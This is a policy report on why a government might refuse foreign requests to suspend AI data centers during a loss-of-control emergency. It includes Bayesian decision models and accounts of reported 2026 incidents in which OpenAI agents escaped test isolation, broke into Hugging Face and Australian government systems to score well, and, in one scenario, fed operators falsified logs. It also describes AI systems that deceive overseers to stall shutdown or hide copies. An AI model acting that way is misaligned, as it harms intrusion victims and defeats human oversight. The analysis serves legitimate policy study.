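# Why a state might refuse to suspend AI infrastructure at other states' request

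## What a suspension request asks and who receives it

In a suspension request, one or more governments warn that a dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) system is running in another country's data centers and ask the government there to switch off some or all of the computing. A government that makes the request is a requesting state, and the government that must decide whether to comply is the host state. A suspension is the temporary stop that the host state orders or secures.

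A data center is a building or campus of computers with its own cooling, network links and usually backup power. An AI data center runs models, each stored as a set of numbers called weights. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, so shutting down one data center does not stop a system that has a copy elsewhere. Running a model also takes far less computing than training it. As Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, the sites that could run a dangerous system are therefore more numerous, smaller and less visible than those that could have produced it. A government may not know that it is a host state until someone tells it.

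### Loss of control

The emergency that prompts a request is a loss of control. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research institute RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) define this as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. An autonomous system acts without a person approving each step, and a general-purpose system can do many kinds of task. Colgan and colleagues adopt the same definition and distinguish loss of control from misuse and ordinary breakdowns, because in both of those cases the authorities can order an owner to act.

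Other definitions of loss of control set different thresholds. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, follows the 2026 International AI Safety Report, under which control is lost only when regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal uses a much broader definition, which includes a system that merely operates beyond the scope its designers intended. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed these and other definitions, found no consensus, and proposed three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" does some harm and is fairly easy to contain. A "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, and perhaps very costly, to contain. A "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction.

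The disagreement matters because two governments can accept the same facts about an incident and still differ over whether it is an emergency. Stix and colleagues also worry that "crying wolf" over lesser events would teach officials to regard the whole danger as speculative. Somani and colleagues found in 2025 that there were no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, and that AI companies' safety frameworks had not converged on how to escalate. A state requesting a suspension therefore has to argue case by case, and probably in a hurry, that the incident is serious enough.

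### From detection to restart

Gruetzemacher divides incident handling into detection, verification, response and recovery. A suspension request splits these stages between states, with one detecting the danger and another having to contain it.

Detection is already weak within a single country. It relies mostly on developers' own tests before release and monitoring afterwards, with few independent checks. Somani and colleagues note that models may behave differently in tests than in use. A foreign government sees even less. It is more likely to notice effects, such as intrusions into its own networks, and must then trace them to a system, an operator and a building.

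The warning has to name all three and reach an official with the power to act. Evidence comes with it or soon after, such as network records, samples of what the system did, and perhaps secret intelligence that the sender would rather not show. The host state will want to check this for itself, and will naturally start by asking the company that runs the system. Colgan and colleagues describe an invented but plausible case in which the company's answer would be misleading. A mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented machines. Over several weeks, the resulting agent (a model that carries out tasks by taking actions on computers) breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, while feeding the firm falsified logs. Their scenario is set inside the United States. If the victims were in one country and the machines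 in another, host-state officials would telephone the firm, which would honestly assure them that nothing was wrong because it had seen only the falsified logs.

Suspensions also vary in size and length. The length depends on the kind of failure that has occurred. For accidental failures, such as many automated systems interacting faster than people can follow, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers, modelled on stock-market trading halts, that are prepared in advance and quick to reset. Against a system that works to undermine human control, he recommends measures that escalate and stay in force until someone has verified that the threat is gone. A host state might agree to a halt of a few hours but balk at one with no end date.

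Restart is the step a hurried request is most likely to leave vague. Gruetzemacher argues that lifting containment before neutralising the threat restores the situation that existed before containment. An adversarial system might have left dormant copies on other devices, or might persuade people to let it run again. Somebody therefore has to judge when it is safe to switch the infrastructure back on, and the request should specify who. If the requesting state decides, the host state gives a foreign government a say over its computing for an unknown period. If the host state decides alone, the requesting state bears the risk that the host will grow impatient, restart too soon and undo the containment.

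### How much to switch off

Requests can vary enormously in scale. The first five rows of the table below adapt a list of escalating responses that Colgan and colleagues drew up for American authorities. The last row adds the national emergency controls on computing that Gruetzemacher discusses. His most severe class of measures goes further, to shutdowns in several countries at once.

| What the requesting state asks for | Who has to act | How it can fail |
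|---|---|---|
| Closing one customer's account, or revoking its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The system holds other accounts that no person knows about |
| Stopping one model | Developer | Copies already run on machines outside the developer's control |
| Shutting one facility | Data center operator | The operator refuses, does not answer, or has itself been compromised |
| Cutting a facility's network links | Internet carriers and exchanges | One missed connection is enough to defeat the measure |
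| Cutting a facility's electricity | Utility, grid operator | Backup power keeps the machines running |
| Stopping all large AI computing in the country | Every large operator, under government order | The system continues on machines abroad |

Broader requests are harder to accept, most obviously because they harm more people who have nothing to do with the incident. Closing an account hurts one customer, while shutting a facility that many firms share also stops the work of uninvolved tenants. Colgan and colleagues put disconnection from the grid last on their ladder of measures because it is the least precise and most damaging. Gruetzemacher considers the extreme case, in which governments shut down power systems to stop an AI and accept catastrophic collateral damage to prevent something worse. He expects leaders to authorise such steps more readily if they know in advance that the harm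 will be manageable, but nobody can now promise that for most countries.

The burden of proof also grows with the size of the request. Records that tie a series of break-ins to one account are a good reason to close that account, but a poor reason to halt every large AI site in a country unless the requesting state can also show that the system has spread or that narrower steps would fail. Often the only convincing way to show this is to try the narrower steps first, which takes time. A larger request also requires more parties to cooperate, many of them private companies with their own customers and contracts.

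Small requests, by contrast, are easy to grant but, as the right-hand column suggests, also easy for a capable AI system to survive. Asking for less therefore makes agreement more likely but reduces the chance that the suspension will be useful.

### Unwilling and unable

A host state may fail to suspend AI infrastructure because it is unwilling or because it is unable, and the two problems need largely different remedies. The United States is currently unable because, as Colgan and colleagues conclude, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut power to an escaped AI system fast enough. New statutes, tested procedures and better switches would help with that, but not with a government that can comply and chooses not to. This report is about refusal, which is the harder political problem.

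From outside, a government that cannot act quickly can look like one that does not want to, because a reluctant government can blame slow courts. Even if a host state has not refused a request, the system keeps running while the state deliberates. Colgan and colleagues note that gentler measures can fail when people cannot agree quickly enough that control has been lost. They add that a capable system might cause such a deadlock on purpose, by deceiving or pressuring the people who would otherwise order the shutdown.

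### The nearest real events

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 came closer to this situation than any earlier ones. Both involved agents built by OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT.

In July, OpenAI tested how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran the tests in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet and disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, the models got around the isolation and broke into the company's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They were trying to do well on the test, and the software developer Willison (2026) writes in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that they went in to steal the answers. On the way they collected login credentials and moved through several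 of Hugging Face's internal computing clusters over a weekend.

Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement. It could tell that an autonomous agent had carried out the intrusion, but not which model was behind it or who was running it. OpenAI supplied that information on 21 July. During those five days, Hugging Face could not have told a state where to send a suspension request, even though it had the attacker's traces on its own machines and the expertise to read them. There had been earlier signs at OpenAI, where agents had used an internal software store to pass messages to one another in May and had caused an outage in that store in early July.

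The second incident predates the Hugging Face affair but came to light only when that affair led OpenAI to review its past training and testing. In the early hours of 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending in Australia. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament. Early press reports dated the breach to 18 July, but the tabled documents give the June date, and OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) also places the events in June. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI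 found no sign that it had reached patient records. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents had also entered systems of the Victorian health department and the New South Wales crime statistics bureau.

OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August. It told the Australian government on 10 September, almost three months after the breach, in an email about a "security vulnerability" to an address that takes tips from the public. Nobody noticed the email until the following afternoon. Technicians confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the Prime Minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived. According to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), the government was not confident that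 it understood what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed officials on 22 September. The warning came from the party that knew most, which offered supporting evidence and had no motive to exaggerate, yet the two sides took twelve days to reach a shared understanding. A message marked as an emergency would surely have moved faster, but one from a rival government would also have met more suspicion.

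Australia's demands concerned disclosure. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of the country's "extreme concern", and complained that the company had reported the breach far too late and in an unacceptable way. The government closed the portal, moved the data, set up a taskforce and opened an inquiry that would consider criminal charges. The affair also strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027. OpenAI apologised and blocked live internet access from the research environments concerned. No demand to shut down the model or a data center, and no request to the US government, appears in the press accounts. The intrusion had ended long before Australia learned of it, so there was little left to suspend.

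The definitions classify the same incident differently. The Medicare agent case was a loss of control under the Hawley-Blumenthal wording but not under the International AI Safety Report's definition, and on the scale of Stix and colleagues it looks like a deviation. Both incidents are also weak precedents for a suspension request because the developer could stop its own models and wanted to, so no host state had to decide whether to suspend them.

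No government is publicly known to have formally asked another to suspend a data center, or a model running in one, because of a loss of control. The US government banned Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but Anthropic is a company under US jurisdiction. Predictions of how a host state would answer a foreign request therefore have to rest on the reasons it would have to agree or refuse, and on how governments have handled other warnings and demands from each other.

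## How a government weighs a request to suspend

A government that could comply with a suspension request must decide how likely it is that the danger is real and whether that probability is high enough to justify suspending. The small model below treats these questions separately. Its numbers are invented for illustration, and they put the host state close to indifferent between suspending and refusing, so that the effect of changing any one of them is easy to see.

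### How far a warning should move belief

Before any warning arrives, the host state has some opinion, however vague, about how likely it is that a dangerous AI system is out of control in its data centers. Call this prior probability p. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the amount by which a warning should raise it. The rule needs two more numbers. One is t, the chance that a warning would come if the danger were real. The other is the false-warning rate f, the chance that a warning would come although the danger was not real, whether because the sender was lying or because it had made a mistake. The host state's credence q, the probability it gives to the danger after hearing the warning, is then

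q = p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

Suppose that p is 0.05, t is 0.95 and f is 0.10. In 2,000 such situations, the danger would be real in 100, and 95 of those would produce a warning. The other 1,900 would produce 190 false warnings. Only 95 of the 285 warnings would be true, so a government that receives one should put the probability that the danger is real at one in three. That is almost seven times the probability before the warning, but the warning is still more likely to be false than true. A requesting state whose own analysts are certain may well mistake this doubt for bad faith.

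Credence is much more sensitive to f, the probability of a warning when there is no danger, than to t, the probability of a warning when the danger is real. Raising t to 1 would increase credence only to 0.34. Halving f to 0.05 would raise it to 0.50, and doubling f to 0.20 would lower it to 0.20. The false-warning rate also differs between senders. If a host state thinks an ally would send a false warning 2% of the time and a rival 30% of the time, its credence should be 0.71 after the ally's warning and 0.14 after the rival's, even if the two messages are identical.

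The prior is harder to estimate, because there is no record of past emergencies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the evidence on risks from future AI capabilities comes from modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. One competent government could start at 0.01 and another at 0.10, and neither would be obviously wrong. The same warning would raise the first government's estimate to 0.09 and the second's to 0.51.

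### When suspending is worth the cost

A credence of one in three does not yet tell the government what to do. In the model, it should suspend if

q·e·H + M > C + A + K + R

The host state weighs the harm it can expect to avoid by suspending, plus any compensation, against what it would give up.

| Symbol | Meaning | Base case | Section |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Prior probability that the danger is real | 0.05 | Doubt that an AI system could be that dangerous |
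| t | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | 0.95 | (above) |
| f | False-warning rate | 0.10 | For deceit: Suspicion that the warning is a cover for sabotage. For error: Distrust after past intelligence failures |
| H | Harm to the host state | $2,000bn | (below) |
| e | Fall in the probability of that harm if this state suspends | 0.1 | (below) |
| M | Compensation | 0 | Paying a state to suspend |
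| C | Economic cost | $20bn | The economic cost of switching off data centers |
| A | Political cost | $10bn | Domestic political penalties for obeying a foreign demand |
| K | Value of keeping or capturing the system | $15bn | The temptation to capture the system |
| R | Loss if rivals keep running | $15bn | Fear that rivals will keep their systems running |

If the danger were certain, suspending would be worth e·H, or $200 billion, to the host state. The costs come to $60 billion. Dividing the costs by the benefit gives the compliance threshold, the lowest credence at which suspending looks better than carrying on:

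(C + A + K + R − M) / (e·H) = 60 / 200 = 0.30

The host state's credence of 0.33 is just above this, so it suspends, for an expected benefit of about $67 billion against costs of $60 billion. If the false-warning rate were 0.12 instead of 0.10, its credence would be 0.29 and it would refuse.

Volcanologists have a similar rule for ordering evacuations. Marzocchi and Woo (2009), in *Principles of volcanic risk metrics*, recommend evacuating when the probability of an eruption exceeds the cost of evacuating divided by the loss it would avert. For Vesuvius, they put the cost of a three-month evacuation at about 8,000 euros per person and the value of a saved life at 800,000 euros, and they assumed that one evacuee in ten would owe their life to the order. This gives a threshold of 0.1, which they note is far below the confidence a scientist would normally want before speaking up. A host state's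 problem is harder because it must also consider whether a rival has faked the threat to get the infrastructure suspended, and because K and R have no counterpart in the volcano case.

H includes only harm to the host state. A system running in one country might do most of its damage in another, in which case H is small even if the incident is severe. The host state could then fully believe the warning and still refuse to suspend the system. Compensation can address this by giving the host some of what other countries gain from the suspension.

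### When no evidence is enough

Suppose copies of the system already run abroad, so switching off this state's data centers lowers the probability of harm by only 0.02. Even if the danger were certain, suspending would be worth only $40 billion to the host state and would still cost $60 billion. The compliance threshold is now 60 / 40, or 1.5. No probability can exceed 1, so no evidence of the danger could justify complying. At these costs, the same is true whenever e is below 0.03.

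The size of e depends mostly on how far the system has spread. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), shutting down a system is relatively straightforward while it remains inside data centers and much harder once it has spread widely across personal computers. If the developer has published the model's weights, nobody can recall them. Stopping the model may also fail to stop what it has started. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) distinguishes stopping a component from stopping the process it belongs to, since other systems and people may already have acted on the component's output.

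Marzocchi and Woo found a similar obstacle to evacuating the outer zone around Vesuvius, which only a very large eruption would reach. About one eruption in ten would be that large, so even if scientists were sure that an eruption was coming, the probability of a very large one would be only about 0.1. Evacuating the outer zone would make sense only if more than a tenth of its residents would owe their lives to the order, which the researchers thought unlikely. They concluded that the emergency plan should stay limited to the inner zone.

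The requesting state cannot overcome a refusal of this kind with more intelligence about how dangerous the system is. It has to lower the costs or raise e, for instance by showing that there are few copies and that it knows where they are. It can also approach the other host states, because if copies run in five countries, a suspension in one may achieve almost nothing alone but a great deal once the other four have acted.

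### The value of waiting

The host state can also delay its decision and ask for more information. In the base case, suspending immediately is worth about $7 billion on average. If inspectors could establish for certain whether the danger was real, and nothing would get worse in the meantime, waiting for them would be worth $47 billion on average, $40 billion more than suspending immediately. There is a one-in-three chance that they would confirm the danger, in which case suspending would bring a net gain of $140 billion. Otherwise, the state would avoid a pointless suspension.

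Economists treat the decision whether to suspend as a case of real options, the theory of decisions that can be postponed. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI, gives the general rule that anyone facing an irreversible cost and an uncertain payoff should usually demand more than a positive expected value before committing. According to the study, waiting is a genuine option only if the possible loss is bounded. The loss may be unbounded if humans lose control of AI.

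The value of waiting for inspectors can fall quickly as the inspection takes longer. Suppose the system is spreading and e halves every day. If the inspection takes one day, e falls to 0.05, and waiting is worth $13 billion on average, which is still better than suspending at once. If it takes two days, e falls to 0.025, and suspending is no longer worthwhile even if the inspectors confirm the danger. Even an infallible inspection is therefore worthless if it takes two days, and the state would have done better to suspend at once, although the warning was probably false. Similarly, in climate economics, *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) concludes that waiting can be best when learning is fast and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and fast tipping points favour early action.

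Marzocchi and Woo offer a rule for officials deciding whether to wait for the next volcano bulletin. Officials compare the chance that the threat will subside, making an evacuation unnecessary, with the extra share of people whom a delay would leave stranded. If the threat is as likely to rise as to fall, and the threshold is 0.1, they should evacuate as soon as waiting would strand another tenth of the population. Around Naples, where roads may jam, that usually means evacuating at once. In a suspension, the copies that get out of reach during a delay correspond to the stranded residents.

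Britain's first Covid-19 lockdown, which began on 23 March 2020, shows how much harm a week's delay can do. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), modelling indicates that a lockdown one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July. The inquiry also found that earlier, milder restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary. Epidemiologists can estimate how fast a virus spreads, but officials may have no idea how fast an AI system is copying itself, and it might speed up if it learned that they were discussing it. In *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a participant in a scenario exercise in Washington recalls that the players shut down a rogue AI internationally, but this took them a few months, and by then a copy was hiding on a few computers elsewhere.

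Speed and certainty conflict most in the largest requests, because these need the most proof. Gruetzemacher concedes that the extremely high confidence needed for a widespread shutdown of critical infrastructure is unlikely to come quickly. A host state whose confidence is below its threshold for suspending has no reason to hurry. It would not have suspended anyway, so it believes it loses nothing by asking for more evidence.

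A short suspension can buy time for an inspection. Carrying on may be less reversible than suspending, because operators can switch machines back on but nobody can call back a copy that has escaped. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four exercises at RAND in which current and former US officials and analysts responded to a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. Participants counted isolating potentially compromised data centers among the "no-regret" steps, meaning those worth taking whoever was responsible. In the example with the spreading system, a one-day isolation that kept e at 0.1 while inspectors worked would be worth up to $33 billion more than letting the system run for that day. A shorter halt reduces C but may not reduce A much, because the leader has still obeyed a foreign demand.

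### Where the model is too simple

Few leaders would put a number on any of the ten symbols, and those who did would probably be too confident in it. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses more than 60,000 probability estimates by 1,894 national security officials from NATO allies and partners. When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. They were especially prone to believing false statements. When they consider a suspension request, this bias could lead officials to believe too readily in the danger if they start by asking whether it is real, or in a plot if they start by asking whether the sender is lying. However, the officials in the study were answering survey questions quickly, and real decisions get more thought. Two minutes of training also reduced their overconfidence significantly.

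K and R are fixed sums in the formula, but their actual values depend on whether the danger is real. A system that is about to escape everyone's control is worth little to its host, and it may also harm rivals that keep running it. If the host state loses K and R only when the warning is false, the compliance threshold falls from 0.30 to 0.26. But a government that thinks it could control the system may want it most if the warning about its power is true. If K were $100 billion when the danger was real and zero otherwise, with R fixed again, the threshold would rise to 0.45.

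A government also has no single credence. Schub (2022), in *Informing the Leader*, argues that leaders short of time rely on advisers who run bureaucracies to gather information, and that these advisers specialise, with some stressing an adversary's political attributes, which are harder to assess, and others its military ones. After a suspension request, a leader might hear about the sender's motives from the foreign ministry and about the cost from the economics ministry, with nobody responsible for combining the two. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024), in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making*, estimated how hawkish 1,134 Cold War decision makers were and found that conflictual policies became more likely as hawks came to dominate the debate, even after allowing for the leader's own views.

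These advisers may also face a question with more than two possible answers. Participants in the RAND exercises had to consider whether China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else had launched the attack. They wanted to confront China if it was responsible and cooperate closely with it if a rogue AI was, and they saw no way to do both. They were also unsure what side effects their emergency measures would have on society, so even C was largely a guess.

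It may be impossible to put a sensible figure on H. Marzocchi and Woo could infer the value of a life from an Italian scheme that offered families 30,000 euros to move away from Vesuvius. That is about 8,600 euros per person to avoid a roughly 1% chance of dying in an eruption, which implies a value of some 860,000 euros per life. Nothing comparable exists for a loss of control. Stix and colleagues used economic damage to rank 12 scenarios from the literature, on a scale that runs up to $555 trillion, almost 280 times the H of the base case. If H were that high, the compliance threshold would drop to about 0.1%, and practically any warning would justify a suspension. Rivals could easily exploit a government that followed the arithmetic that far, because they would soon learn that a bare warning was enough to make it switch off its data centers and would have a strong reason to send false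 ones.

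## Suspicion that the warning is a cover for sabotage

Before acting on a warning, a host state has to consider what the sender would gain by lying, and a rival could gain a good deal. Suspicion of a lie can lead the host state to reject a true warning, even if it takes the dangers of AI seriously.

### Why a rival's word carries little information

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it, it commits nobody to anything and the receiver cannot check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, is the standard analysis. In its model, a sender knows how serious a situation is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a receiver who does not know decides how strongly to respond. The receiver wants the response to match the seriousness of the situation, but the sender wants a stronger one, by a fixed amount b. Because the receiver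 knows this, it discounts what it hears, so the sender exaggerates further, and precise reports become impossible to believe.

Vague reports can still be credible. If b is 0.1 and every level of seriousness is equally likely, the sender can credibly convey only whether the level is below or above 0.3. Dangers of 0.35 and 0.95 then produce the same alarm, and the receiver responds to both at 0.65. Once b reaches 0.25, no report is informative, even though both sides still agree that greater dangers deserve stronger responses.

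A rival's suspension request may be even less informative, because the rival may want the data centers off whether or not there is any danger. If the rival would send the same warning either way, t and f are equal, and by Bayes' rule the host state's credence stays at 0.05.

Few governments would assume that a rival always lies, but even slight suspicion can lead a state to refuse. Suppose that the base case's false-warning rate of 0.10 consists entirely of honest error, and that suspected deceit raises it to the 0.30 assumed earlier for a rival. The host state's credence in the warning is then only 0.14, well below the compliance threshold, so it refuses. The rate reaches 0.30 if the host state believes that the rival would fake a warning in just 22% of the situations in which the rival had nothing to report.

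Fear of sabotage also raises the threshold. If the sender is lying, the host state may lose more than the cost of the halt, because the sender may use the halt to steal secrets or attack. If this added an average of $50 billion to the cost of halting on a false warning, the threshold would rise from 0.30 to 0.44.

### What a deceiver could gain

The most obvious gain from a false warning is time. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so a halt seldom destroys much work, but it does stop progress while it lasts. That delay is worth more when the race is close and the winner stands to gain more. US President Donald Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and a government that believed this might go to great lengths to gain a few weeks. Chinese commentators already attribute such a strategy to Washington. Asia Times (2026) quotes a July commentary in the state-run Global Times,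 according to which the United States no longer expects to knock China out of the race and is trying to prolong its advantage as long as possible.

A halt can also win customers for the deceiving state's companies. Businesses that rely on an AI service cannot wait long for it to return, and some that switch to a foreign provider will stay with it.

A state that gives a false warning might also learn about the facility. A requesting state can reasonably ask for network records, power readings or a visit by inspectors to confirm that the machines are off, and all of these would reveal what the host state has built. Even from outside, the requesting state could observe who gives the order, how long the shutdown takes, and which sites stay on because the armed forces need them.

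A suspension could make the host state easier to attack. Cyber defences that depend on AI would be weaker, technicians would be busy, and the host state might install software that the requesting state had supplied, supposedly to find or remove the dangerous system.

The halt itself causes the loss of time and customers, so those losses grow with its length and breadth. The risk of espionage and attack depends mostly on whether the host state admits inspectors and software along with the request. It can often refuse both and still switch off the machines.

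### A published case for sabotage

A host state can see that people abroad have considered sabotaging its data centers, because *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) discusses it openly. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds.

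Hendrycks and colleagues list possible measures in order of escalation, beginning with spying on developers' messages and devices. Covert sabotage comes next, such as corrupting a training run or making chips fail more often. They note that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which makes sabotage harder to detect. Above that are open cyberattacks on data centers or power plants, then physical attacks on them, and finally wider hostilities.

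Hendrycks and colleagues believe this situation already exists and can be stable. If a rival is racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, a state is in danger whether the rival loses control of the system or keeps it. The state therefore has a strong motive to stop the project. It also has the means, because sabotage is relatively easy and protection is hard. Burying a large data center could make construction take three to five times as long, and hackers and disloyal employees could still get in. If every power expects a bid for dominance to fail, none has much reason to attempt one. Hendrycks and colleagues think the resulting stalemate could delay superintelligence and prevent many losses of control without lengthy treaty negotiations.

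States have to maintain the stalemate, however. "Superintelligence Strategy" recommends that they make the escalation ladder common knowledge, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for something worse, and that they build data centers far from cities. It also recommends inspections that distinguish threatening projects from ordinary commercial services.

This reasoning undermines warnings, whatever its merits as deterrence. A state that accepts it wants a rival's leading project stopped whether or not the rival has lost control. A suspension request made without evidence or risk to the sender therefore gives the rival no information about whether it has lost control. A false request would even be a convenient form of sabotage, because the target would switch off its own machines.

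Other parts of the argument favour compliance. A host state that takes MAIM seriously has to consider that refusing might provoke an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest joint off-switches, which states could agree on before a crisis, when nobody knows whose system will fail. And a state that can already sabotage a facility secretly has little need to send a false warning, which would identify its sender and alert the target, whereas covert sabotage may leave few traces. The suspicion is most plausible when the warning comes from a rival that wants a project stopped but cannot sabotage it secretly.

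### China's reaction to a proposed slowdown

In September 2026, Chinese officials and commentators had to respond to an American warning about AI that came with demands for restrictions on China. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on 12 September. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet, and he called for slower improvement of AI models so that safety work could keep up. His plan started with independent evaluators inside AI companies, then moved to coordination among companies in democracies, and later with authoritarian governments. He wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

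Amodei wanted Washington to help preserve that lead. He asked it to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centers outside the country (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

The Chinese response focused on Amodei's motives. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI as 'Cold War' tactic* (2026) reports that Global Times called his essay a "Cold War playbook" whose true agenda was to curb China's AI development. The commerce ministry took the essay as further proof that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony, although, as Stan points out, Amodei was writing on his personal blog, not for the White House. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy observer, complained that Amodei accepted the need to cooperate with China while advocating restrictions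 to slow it down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun was milder, warning that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt global AI governance and saying that all parties should work together.

*Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that on the same weekend, China's minister of state security published an essay about six principal risks from AI, including a threat to the political regime. The Chinese government could therefore believe in the danger and still distrust an American who warned of it. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, quoted in ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States wants it from China while restricting China's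 access to computing.

Trump was also suspicious of efforts to slow AI development. Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) reports that on 14 September he called them part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could allow China to overtake the United States. Within two days of each other, prominent voices in Beijing and Washington each described a slowdown as a way for the other country to get ahead.

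A state may suspect that a warning is a cover for sabotage even when the warning is sincere. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) argues that political analysts in Beijing read the same blogs and papers as their American counterparts but look in them for a coordinated plot against China, and so miss how deeply many Americans believe what they write. At a conference in Seoul, Zhang told a Chinese attendee that Amodei favours American dominance in AI because he is committed to liberal democracy. The man found this almost too simple to be true. Zhang also observes that Chinese AI engineers, who know the American AI community best, are starting to conclude that anti-Chinese ideology is that community's only motive.

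The comparison with a suspension request is loose. Amodei holds no public office, he proposed a gradual slowdown of a whole industry, and he did not claim that a particular Chinese data center housed a dangerous system. Chinese officials were also speaking in public, shortly before a summit at which the two countries' leaders expected to discuss AI, and may have been more open in private. Still, Chinese readers did not have to infer a competitive motive because Amodei had stated one, which suggests that a requesting state should keep its trade demands out of its warning.

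### Chinese influence and American data centers

Many American politicians and industry groups blame China for domestic opposition to data centers. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* reports that in June 2026 the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the FBI and White House advisers for a briefing on alleged propaganda by China, Russia and Iran. In its letter, the committee cited an estimate that opposition campaigns had delayed or obstructed about $45.8 billion of projects in Virginia alone. *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers* reports that Senator Tom Cotton requested a Justice Department investigation, and that Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said places trying to build data centers were "getting bombarded" with foreign propaganda.

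OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) describes a real Chinese operation that used ChatGPT accounts, which the company banned. The users probably worked for a private Chinese firm with provincial governments as clients. Posing as Americans, they produced comments and cartoons that blamed data centers for rising electricity bills, and posted them on X alongside links to legitimate news stories. In late August, X announced that it had identified about 200,000 accounts in a suspected Chinese bot farm, and that 200 of them had posted in ways that could manipulate the debate about American AI and energy policy.

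Hardly anyone seems to have read the posts. Darren Linvill, a disinformation researcher at Clemson University, searched an archive of suspended accounts for a hashtag visible in X's screenshots. Stan (2026) reports in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* that he found 90 posts, all from January, and identified at least 59 accounts with no engagement. His search did not cover all 200 accounts, but OpenAI had reached a similar conclusion about the campaign it uncovered. According to SlashGear's *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers*, the company put that campaign in the least effective category of a standard scale for disinformation.

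The evidence for a larger campaign is thin. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* reports that industry groups admitted they could not say how many hostile posts came from China or its proxies. Their examples came from accounts in South Asia, Africa and Poland. A think tank's report in May accused Chinese state media, foreign billionaires and American leftists of working together, but WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm* found little direct evidence in it.

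American opposition to data centers, by contrast, is easy to document. A Gallup survey in May found that 71% opposed them in their own communities. The University of Pennsylvania put the figure at 61% in August, up 12 percentage points in about half a year. A few hundred little-read posts cannot plausibly account for opposition this widespread. DiResta concludes in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that China is exploiting a genuine American concern that it did not create.

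A covert campaign aimed at voters differs from an open request between governments, but officials can make the same mistake with both. They may dismiss a claim when they discover that a rival is spreading it, although the rival may be doing so because the claim is true and useful. If Beijing warned Washington about a system in a Virginia data center, some members of Congress would see the warning as another Chinese attempt to stop American AI. They might be right that China would benefit, but the system could still be dangerous.

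### Officials rehearse the dilemma

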